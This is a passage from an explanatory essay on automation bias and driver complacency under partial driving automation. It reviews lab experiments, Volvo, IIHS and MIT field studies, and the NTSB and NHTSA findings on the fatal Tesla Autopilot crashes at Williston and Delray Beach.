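The students' decisions also depended on where they would have to stop. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to pull over even if the less reliable of the two sources was the one reporting trouble, but in an unsafe one they showed no preference between stopping and driving on.

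Skitka calls this an action bias, because the students sometimes set aside the more reliable source in order to do something. It could also be ordinary caution. Suppose the computer is right 80 percent of the time and warns of trouble, the gauges are right 90 percent of the time and read normal, and the two make their mistakes independently. If trouble was as likely as not to begin with, the probability that the engine is really in trouble is

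(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The more reliable source is probably right, but believing it is the best policy only if both mistakes are equally bad. A driver facing a three-in-ten chance of ruining a new engine has good reason to stop if stopping takes only a few minutes. That chance depends heavily on how common engine trouble is, which Skitka did not specify, and it would be much lower if engine trouble were rare. The preference went away when stopping became dangerous, which suggests that the students were weighing the consequences of each mistake.

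The nuclear version gave a similar result. Sixty-one students played the shift supervisor of a power plant whose computer and gauges gave conflicting readings on whether the reactor core was overheating. An emergency shutdown could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours. In slightly more than two-thirds of their choices, the students followed the source that indicated overheating, whether it was the computer or the gauges. They leaned towards a shutdown more strongly when failing to act might release radioactivity.

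In the aircraft version, the computer and the gauges both indicated that action was needed. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine plane. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. With no option to do nothing, the students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference. Their average score was 0.01.

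That average combines two clusters of students' scores, around –0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign of important individual differences in how people treat automated information. The design of the experiment offers a simpler explanation. In six of the 18 choices, the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly +0.33 by siding with the computer in every tie, or –0.33 by siding with the gauges. So the clusters probably consist of sensible people who broke ties consistently, and include very few who would follow a computer against better evidence.

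The preference for action also casts some doubt on the simulator results. The aid always recommended pressing a button, while the gauges usually indicated that the students should do nothing or press a different one. Some of the students who obeyed a wrong directive may have done so because it called for action, and they might have obeyed a flashing gauge just as readily. The pilots who responded to the engine fire warning were also taking an action when they shut down an engine, and a pilot might reasonably fear ignoring a real fire more than losing one healthy engine out of several. A commission error therefore does not prove that someone trusted the aid because it was a machine.

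### What a choice on paper leaves out

Skitka concluded, by elimination, that commission errors come mainly from a failure to look. The scenarios make discounting less likely as a general habit, but unlike in the simulator, students answered at their own pace and had no joystick to operate. They also read the same story repeatedly with different percentages, which encourages people to compare the percentages. Someone who compares them calmly on paper might still defer to a computer in the ten seconds before a gauge resets.

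Mosier and her colleagues later studied pilots who had to diagnose a fault and could look up any cockpit reading they wanted. When the information conflicted, the pilots took longer and checked more of it. When they also had to hurry, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

The car scenario is less like driving than its setting suggests, because its computer only gives warnings. The driver in the scenario knows that something may be wrong and only has to decide what to believe, whereas a driver whose partly automated car is heading for a stopped vehicle first has to notice the problem. The preference for action does not help there, because it depends on some source indicating that action is needed, and a car that has not detected the obstacle gives no warning.

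Mosier points out that modern pilots spend much of their time checking that their instruments agree with each other, because the instruments are so reliable that agreement usually means they are right. But she notes that a perfectly consistent set of displays "does no good" if a truck has stalled on the runway. For a driver, obstacles like this are the main hazard, and they may be visible only through the windscreen.

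### An explanation based on attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Psychologists had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, the first in people who monitor a machine and the second in people who take advice from one. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with a reliable machine gives less attention to the underlying information, and so doesn't notice when the machine misses a problem or gives a wrong directive.

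They also described how the habit builds up. With each uneventful stretch, the person learns that inattention does no harm, so their attention declines further. Noticing a failure can reverse this for a while. By this account, months of smooth driving can make a driver complacent even if the driver doesn't over-trust the car.

Most of the results above fit the idea that these errors come from how people divide their attention, not from a lack of skill. Both professionals and students make them, and a partner doesn't help much if both people have moved their attention elsewhere. In the scenarios, where Skitka gave participants the information directly and they could hardly miss it, they showed no preference for the computer.

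The phantom memories fit the theory only if "attention" covers more than where someone looks. Parasuraman and Manzey allow for this by also counting as inattentive people who look at the right reading without taking it in. That is reasonable, and experiments by Manzey's group with hidden readings found some people who seemed to do this. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because if people who make the error count as inattentive whether or not they looked, an experimenter needs an independent measure of attention to show that the theory is wrong.

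Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The crew study is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the trained students still made many commission errors. But if omission and commission errors have the same cause, it is harder to explain why training seemed to reduce only one of them. Most likely, the cause is the same but people have different opportunities to correct it.

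Attention explains the preference for action least well. The students in the car and nuclear scenarios had all the information and had demonstrably taken it in, but they still sided with whichever source called for action, so inattention can't be the reason. The preference seems to come from how people weigh the consequences of acting and not acting, and it would still cause commission errors in someone who never looked away.

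## How drivers behave on test tracks and over weeks of road use

In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars reported three experiments with real cars on a Swedish test track. They tested whether a car could prevent most omission errors by keeping its driver's eyes on the road, as it should if people miss failures because they stop looking. Most drivers watched the road, but more than a quarter of those who had to avoid an obstacle themselves drove into it.

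### An obstacle behind the lead car

The 106 drivers all worked for Volvo, but none had a job developing automated driving or testing cars. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 whose experimental software steered and kept a constant distance behind another XC90. A robot drove the lead car, mostly at 70 km/h (43 mph), and there was no other traffic. The researchers told every driver to supervise the car and explained that steering or braking would override the automation.

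After 30 minutes of driving, the car came to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could glimpse it in a curve 14 seconds before reaching it, but then the lead car hid it again. The lead car swerved around the obstacle at the last moment, leaving the driver about three seconds, or just under 60 metres, to act.

| Experiment | Drivers | What they learned beforehand | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
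|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car is designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but supervise it | None | The car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 (31%) |
| 3, first half | 30 | Half an hour of training, with videos of situations the car could not handle | To look at the road | 7 (23%) |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same training | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

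In the first experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began steering before the car braked. But the researchers had practically told the drivers that the car could drive itself, so their trust is not surprising.

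In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a message if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. Longer lapses set off a stronger warning and made the car slow down gently. With these reminders, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, but five of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag. All five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

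Fifteen minutes earlier, these drivers had also seen the car drift into the next lane, and six of the 16 had done nothing about it. Their inaction was closer to a commission error, because they let the car steer the wrong way. Even after seeing this mistake, some drivers evidently didn't expect a different one.

In the third experiment, the researchers told drivers outright that the car would not detect objects on the road. Most heard this in a class between one day and two weeks before the drive. Sixteen of the 60 drivers still crashed. Reminders to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who got them crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't get them. With groups this small, the true effect of the reminders could be anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 more.

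### Seeing the obstacle and leaving it to the car

In the second and third experiments combined, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. The researchers say all 21 had their eyes on the obstacle, which slightly overstates it. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so watching the road probably does help. But 15 of the 76 drivers, about one in five, watched the road throughout the final five seconds and still hit the obstacle.

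According to the researchers, these drivers expected the car to act. They compare the driver and the car to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8.

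This is still an omission error, since the driver fails to respond because the automation has not. But when a blind-spot light fails to come on, the driver lacks information that a look over the shoulder would supply. Here, the driver has the information but is wrong about whose job it is to act on it, so a camera that tracks the driver's gaze can't detect the mistake. This is also over-trust in the strict sense, whereas Skitka's students relied on an aid they underrated.

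The belief can cause a crash even when it is not very firm. A car braking hard (at 8 metres per second squared) from 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. With 58 metres available, the driver has to be braking within about 1.8 seconds of the lead car's swerve. An alert driver can do that, but not after waiting a second to see whether the car will brake. Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined 76 drivers in the same test-track design and found that those who crashed were generally later at each step of their response.

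This behavior may not all have been due to trust. The drivers rated their trust afterward, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may say "I trusted the car" because it is the most natural excuse. Some also said, correctly, that this was a controlled test and hitting the target was probably not dangerous. The researchers think it less likely, but possible, that some drivers looked at the obstacle without registering it.

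The experiments also had no group that drove the same route manually, so nobody knows how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without any automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator study, compares driving with and without automation. In all three events where a hazard developed, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on than when driving manually, and had less time left to avoid a collision. The researchers found an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at one of the pedestrians, but suspected that it was due to chance. Part of the delay in responding may be the time it takes drivers to get their hands back to the wheel. Still, the Volvo researchers' explanation predicts that drivers would act later without clearly looking later.

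### Four weeks with a Volvo

Thirty minutes on a test track is too short to show what habits drivers form. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and MIT's AgeLab lent volunteers in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving it. The car's Pilot Assist system combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and requires the driver to hold the wheel.

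*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten Volvo drivers were three times as likely to show disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. By then they were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, so disengagement seems to increase when the car also steers. Press accounts of this trial often repeat the lower figures, more than double and over 12 times, that IIHS originally published in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS withdrew those figures after it found errors in the video coding and had all the Volvo footage recoded.

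*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the same ten drivers again along with 19 others, gives an odds ratio of 17.4 for the comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks. IIHS presents the corrected 17 as the change from the beginning of the month to the end, but the paper's odds ratio for that change is 9.55. Both figures are very uncertain; the range for the 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

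These ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two. The later figure is still a small amount of time. Together, the drivers used the system on highways for about an hour in the last two weeks, so they had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes.

Reagan and colleagues divided their 29 drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project. Their broadest measure was the share of highway time that drivers spent on "visual-manual" activities, which included holding a phone, using the car's controls, eating and grooming.

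| Group | Drivers | Hours with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, weeks 3–4) | Busy when driving manually (weeks 1–2, weeks 3–4) | Busy with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, weeks 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.6, 1.0 | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% |
| B | 10 | 2.4, 0.6 | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% |
| C | 9 | 18.0, 7.9 | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out cautious with Pilot Assist and then relaxed, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey thought complacency would develop. Group C was busy with something else for about a third of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were busy with other things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Weighted by hours driven, the percentages support this for the month as a whole only in group C (32 percent with Pilot Assist and 17 percent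 without). The corresponding figures were about 11 and 14 percent for group A, and 11 and 12 percent for group B.

Group C supplied most of the Pilot Assist driving, so its result deserves the most weight. It also differed from the other groups in that its members drove more on highways, had both software updates and received different training. The researchers had mostly told groups A and B about the system's limitations, but emphasised its benefits to group C. That may have made group C readier to relax, although the trial can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of the other differences.

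The automation doesn't account for all of the raw gap in group C either. After allowing for repeated observations of the same drivers, Reagan and colleagues estimated that Pilot Assist multiplied the odds of visual-manual activity by 2.25 in the first two weeks and 1.34 in the last two, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. A few people who often did other things while driving probably also used the system a lot. Another weakness of the measure is that a driver holding a phone may be looking at the road. The trial shows that people find other things to do when the car steers, but it couldn't measure how often they would have missed a stopped car.

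### Learning to answer the warnings

Warnings should limit such habits. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to the warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 over a month. Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver turned the wheel slightly or used certain controls. If it detected neither, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light for up to 15 seconds before sounding alarms. If the driver ignored those too, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

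In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Almost all ended at the silent stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of these silent alerts rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that went past the silent stage fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also ended the silent alerts about half a second sooner.

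So the drivers learned to do what the warnings required, and did it faster, but they also became less engaged around each alert. Over the month, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the period from ten seconds before a silent alert to ten seconds after it ended. IIHS reports that drivers also looked away and did other things more in these periods. Drivers can nudge the wheel without paying attention to the road, just as people can keep the logs Bainbridge described without paying attention to what they record.

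An alert does not prove that a driver was inattentive. In about half of the silent alerts for which the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, while ten drivers had none. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around alerts, so they didn't measure what drivers did during the rest of the trip.

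Tesla owners give similar accounts. In the interview study *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and told the driver to take over. Such interviews can't show how common such lapses are.

It is somewhat encouraging that the prospect of losing Autopilot for the trip changed drivers' behavior within weeks, which is more than the order to verify achieved in Skitka's crew experiment. But drivers could keep Autopilot on by moving the wheel, even if they weren't paying attention. A camera that checks the driver's gaze would measure something closer to attention, though on the Volvo test track, watching the road was not always enough to prevent a crash.

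### The drivers who always responded in time

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT came to a much more favourable conclusion in 2019. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they filmed Tesla drivers in everyday use and found 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged. They picked out 8,729 that involved a "tricky situation", meaning one that challenged the system. Several people watched each of these and agreed that in every case the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. Fridman's team called this "functional vigilance".

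Rei's *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives slightly different totals. In about 91 percent of the tricky situations, the driver had acted before the problem arose. Drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of the 323,384 miles covered, or about 112,500 miles. By these figures, a tricky situation came up roughly once every 13 miles.

A perfect record over 8,729 situations doesn't rule out rare failures. If the situations were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,900. At one tricky situation every 13 miles, that would mean a missed failure about every 37,500 miles. An average American drives that far in about three years, and fatal crashes happen far less often than that.

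The way the researchers chose their cases is a bigger problem. They started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, which usually happens because the driver has noticed something and taken over. If a driver misses a hazard and it passes harmlessly, because the other car moves or Autopilot handles it after all, Autopilot stays engaged and the lapse never enters the sample. A lapse that ended in a crash would probably have shown up, but the data contained no crashes. The method was therefore likely to miss most omission errors, the kind that matters most here.

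The sample may also have favoured careful drivers. In a critical article for The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer points out that the researchers recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, where many people are fans of the company or own its shares. Before driving MIT's cars, short-term participants had their criminal and driving records checked and received more training than buyers normally get. Niedermeyer discloses that he and Fridman had fallen out, so his remarks about Fridman's motives are best left aside. But the recruitment is a weakness, because people who volunteer to be filmed using a product they admire have a reason to use it well.

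The version of Autopilot may explain even more. According to Rei, fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second generation of hardware, and most of the miles were driven on older software. Fridman's team suggested that drivers learned Autopilot's limits through use, and that it had trouble often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. Other researchers tested a similar idea on 48 people in a driving simulator, using an emergency braking system that could miss hazards, work perfectly or raise false alarms. When the system was less sensitive to hazards, people were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. If that holds on the road, drivers could become worse at supervising Autopilot as it improves.

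Frequent trouble can't be the whole explanation, though. At highway speed, one tricky situation every 13 miles is about one every 13 minutes, and the drivers in Volvo's second experiment had also seen their car fail 15 minutes before they reached the garbage bag. The Tesla owners had often had months to learn which situations Autopilot handled badly, which probably let them take over early. That experience would help them much less with a kind of failure they had never met. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent, according to The Drive.

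A later paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analyzes 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical highway driving. In a passage quoted by Electrek, the researchers report that drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and did not make up for this with longer glances ahead. Some of that difference would arise anyway, since people tend to look at the road when they have just taken over. The finding is also compatible with Fridman's result, because someone who looks away more may still respond in time to every familiar problem. Neither study measured how such a driver copes with an unfamiliar one.

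### Google's employees

The Volvo researchers concluded that a carmaker must either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they are still driving and the car is only assisting. Google had faced the same choice several years earlier. In 2012 and 2013 it let employees outside its self-driving team commute on highways in its automated cars, on condition that they watch the road the whole time, and it filmed them.

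The employees knew about the cameras but still stopped paying attention. While travelling at about 65 mph, one turned round to find a laptop in the back seat and charge a phone from it. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on makeup or used their phones, and that one had fallen asleep. He said that those who had lost track of what was happening around them found it hard to take over.

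Google published only a handful of incidents and no rates, so its trial can't be compared directly with the IIHS or MIT results. A company may also have commercial reasons to prefer one product to another. But Google's engineers had far more footage than they published, and they were judging their own system, which they had every reason to want to sell. Google dropped the plan for a supervised highway system and set out to build cars that would not need a driver to watch them.

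## Williston, 2016: a crossing truck that neither car nor driver braked for

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone. It was the first fatal US crash of a car under partial automation. Most of what is known about the crash comes from data stored in the car, which the NTSB analysed in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

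### Up to ten seconds to see the truck

The highway, US-27A, has two lanes each way, a wide median and a speed limit of 65 mph. Side roads and driveways open directly onto it. The truck came from the opposite direction and turned left across the Tesla's lanes. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness reported that nothing blocked either driver's view.

The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph, a speed the driver had set 1 minute 51 seconds earlier. The car recorded no further action by him. It came over a crest 1,132 feet before the junction, and the NTSB calculated that each driver then had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and respond.

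The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules and oversees recalls, concluded from its own reconstruction that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds (*ODI Resume*, 2017). For part of that time he might have seen only a truck waiting to turn, because the witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck started across.

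Seven seconds is still far more than the three seconds drivers had on Volvo's test track. At 74 mph, a car covers about 232 metres in seven seconds. It needs about 68 metres to stop if it brakes hard (at 8 metres per second squared, as before), so the driver could have waited almost five seconds before braking and still stopped short of the truck.

### Why the car did not brake

The Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking were both on, but neither reacted, and the cruise control held the car's speed. The stored data contain no sign that the car detected the truck.

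Emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree that there was a hazard. NHTSA explains that the camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so it would not recognise the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was built to pick out vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the car's path, so it poses much the same problem for radar as a stopped car. With cruise control on, the Tesla could also brake for an object that the camera could not classify, but only if both sensors had detected it.

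Carmakers knew that automatic braking handled crossing vehicles poorly. In a project for NHTSA that reported in 2011, engineers tested automatic braking on crossing vehicles, and the systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. A crossing vehicle may enter the sensors' view only shortly before impact, and a car that braked for everything that might cross its path would often brake unnecessarily. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their systems, and none had designed its braking for crossing traffic up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target.

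A driver could easily have missed this distinction. On that trip alone, the cruise control had picked up a vehicle ahead seven times.

### Twenty-five seconds of steering-wheel contact

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The car monitored the driver's engagement by measuring torque, the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. It detected this force seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time.

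The car also displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six of those warnings escalated to a chime, but none to the second, louder chime. At highway speed, the software allowed one to five minutes without detected hands before the first message, and the longest such stretch lasted nearly six minutes. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, the same as the number of messages, so he probably touched it only when prompted. Drivers in the later month-long Tesla trial learned to do much the same.

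The 25 seconds may understate how long he held the wheel. According to the NTSB, the weight of a driver's hands was enough to register, but in the later trial the sensor often missed a hand resting on the wheel. The larger problem is that driving depends on vision, which steering-wheel torque does not measure, so the NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement. Drivers have since crashed in cars with camera-based monitoring too.

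Infrequent checks make the measure worse. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first message to two or three minutes at highway speed, and began locking drivers out of Autopilot after repeated warnings. But a car at 74 mph covers about two and a half miles in two minutes. A European rule that was about to take effect required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, but even 15 seconds is longer than the Williston driver had to see the truck.

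### An omission error, with a gap in the record

The automation failed to detect the truck and the driver did not respond to it, which is very close to a pure omission error. He made no commission error regarding the truck, because the car gave him no message about it that he could have wrongly followed.

It is harder to establish that he failed to respond *because* the car was silent. Skitka compared her students with others who had no aid, but a single crash has no comparison group. Drivers also crash on this road without automation. Florida recorded 84 crashes in five years on the surrounding ten miles, four of them fatal. Still, a driver steering for himself could hardly have gone 37 minutes with so little contact with the wheel, and he would have had more reason to look ahead.

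Nobody knows where the driver was looking. No camera filmed him, and the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. Phone records show no call or text near the time of the crash, but examinations of his phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged. The NTSB concluded that he was inattentive but could not determine why. NHTSA wrote that the crash appeared to involve at least seven seconds of distraction.

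Both agencies inferred inattention largely because the driver did nothing. This inference can be wrong, because some drivers in the Volvo experiments watched the obstacle and left the car to deal with it. But they had only three seconds to realise their mistake. A driver would need far firmer trust to watch a truck block the road for much longer without touching the brake, so it is more likely that this driver was not looking, or not taking in what he saw.

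The NTSB also found that the driver's use of Autopilot showed both over-reliance and "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The evidence is strong for over-reliance but weaker for misunderstanding. The investigators wrote that he either did not know of the guidance in the owner's manual or did not heed it, and a driver who ignores a warning may still understand it.

Tesla had also given him conflicting information about the road. It wrote in the manual that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was for highways with entry and exit ramps, which US-27A does not have. But its software classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed 90 mph there. A driver judging by the car's behavior could reasonably have concluded that Autopilot was meant for such a road.

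### The NTSB's finding and NHTSA's

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on automation. The truck driver had just as long to see the Tesla, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield. He had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but investigators could not tell whether it had impaired him. The NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

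Eight months earlier, in January 2017, NHTSA had closed its own inquiry, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without identifying a defect. NHTSA was deciding whether the cars had a safety defect, whereas the NTSB looks for the causes of a crash. The emergency braking was not designed to brake for crossing traffic, so its failure to do so was not a defect.

NHTSA also had to consider misuse by owners, because US law can treat the resulting risk as a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and found that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who might stop paying attention or fall asleep. It accepted that Tesla had dealt with the risk, citing the stricter warnings introduced after the crash. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed, and it later reversed its position.

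The NTSB had the better argument on this point. NHTSA itself wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind", and in the Williston data, an apparently inattentive driver satisfied the safeguard for 37 minutes. The revised warnings still allowed minutes to pass between checks.

### The 40 percent figure

NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. If correct, this would have been important evidence that the system's everyday benefits outweighed its rare failures. Tesla repeatedly cited the figure to defend itself after later fatal crashes, according to The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*.

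NHTSA did not publish the data behind its safety claim for Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small Maryland statistics firm, sued for the data, obtained them in November 2018 and published its analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The mileage at installation was missing for most of the cars that had been driven before they received Autosteer. NHTSA had counted these cars' crashes but left out many of their miles.

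| What the data show about mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| A range only | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| An upper limit only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Nothing (NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
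| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Based on the totals, the crash rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles from that period. Without those 18 crashes, the earlier rate is 1.05 and the fall is 23 percent.

The cars in the second row had also covered roughly 59 million miles that NHTSA assigned to neither period. If those miles were split evenly before and after installation, both rates would be about 0.72 and the improvement would disappear. Nobody knows the true split, so this calculation shows only how much the result depends on the missing mileage.

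For the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21. This doesn't establish that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars are only 13 percent of the total and the data exclude any car wrecked before Autosteer became available, which makes the earlier rate look too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found, implausibly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, and it warned that even these data may be unreliable. Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot’s Steering Feature* (2019) notes that the firm had criticised NHTSA before, but readers can check the firm's objection against the counts.

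The comparison also had flaws that better mileage records would not have fixed. It counted all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Some of the miles before installation were driven before the cars had collision warning and emergency braking, which could have reduced crashes on their own. By May 2018, NHTSA was describing its own assessment as "cursory".

### Driver error or designer error

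In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton argued that the crash was primarily the designers' mistake. They used a model from psychology in which people's expectations direct what they look for, and what they find updates their expectations. The driver had used Autopilot for about nine months and publicly tested what it could do. In their account, he came to expect too much of Autopilot because it nearly always worked, and he stopped monitoring.

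They borrowed the term "designer error" from Alphonse Chapanis, who had studied why Second World War bomber pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. They argued that Tesla had set the Williston driver up to fail by requiring him to keep watching a highly reliable machine. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

The argument about design is sound even if we don't know what the driver believed. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the account of his expectations is subjective and that nobody can validate it.

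They say he should have noticed the truck, checked the display and the car's behaviour to see whether the car had detected it too, and taken over on finding that it had not. But drivers on Volvo's test track crashed while waiting to see what the car would do. NHTSA advised drivers never to wait for automatic braking once they perceive a threat. That advice is safer, but drivers who follow it must act as if the automation were absent when it may be about to work.

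### Delray Beach, 2019: ten seconds after switching on

Before dawn on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 struck a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. As in Williston, the car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, the driver died, and neither he nor the car had braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no force on the wheel. At that speed, it would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds without detecting any.

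The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance. The evidence of inattention is weaker than at Williston. Less than eight seconds without steering torque proves little, particularly since the NTSB had already called torque a poor measure of attention. The Tesla driver also had less time to react. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started across only after that. To stop in time, the Tesla driver would have had to brake within about two seconds, in the dark. The NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have taken evasive action is plausible, but such a driver might still have crashed.

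He had been on watch for only ten seconds, so if he was inattentive, the cause can't have been vigilance fading over time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore doesn't explain that crash. It may not explain Williston either, because the driver there had slowed almost to a stop and taken manual control, then switched Autosteer back on only 6.2 minutes before impact.

A habit learned on earlier trips fits the short interval better. The Delray Beach driver had owned the car for about three months and drove this route to work every day. If he had become complacent in the way Parasuraman and Manzey describe, he could have relaxed as soon as Autopilot came on. He may also have wanted to look away before Autopilot had any effect on him, and switched it on so that he could do something else. There is little evidence for either explanation. His phone records show no call or text, and his wife said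 he had been vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car.

Limiting Autopilot to the roads Tesla designed it for would have kept it off at both crash sites. The highway at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla to build in such a limit and asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that manufacturers did so. Tesla later told investigators that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a verification method, and the NTSB listed NHTSA's failure to develop one among the factors contributing to the second crash.

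## Mountain View, 2018: a car that steered itself out of its lane

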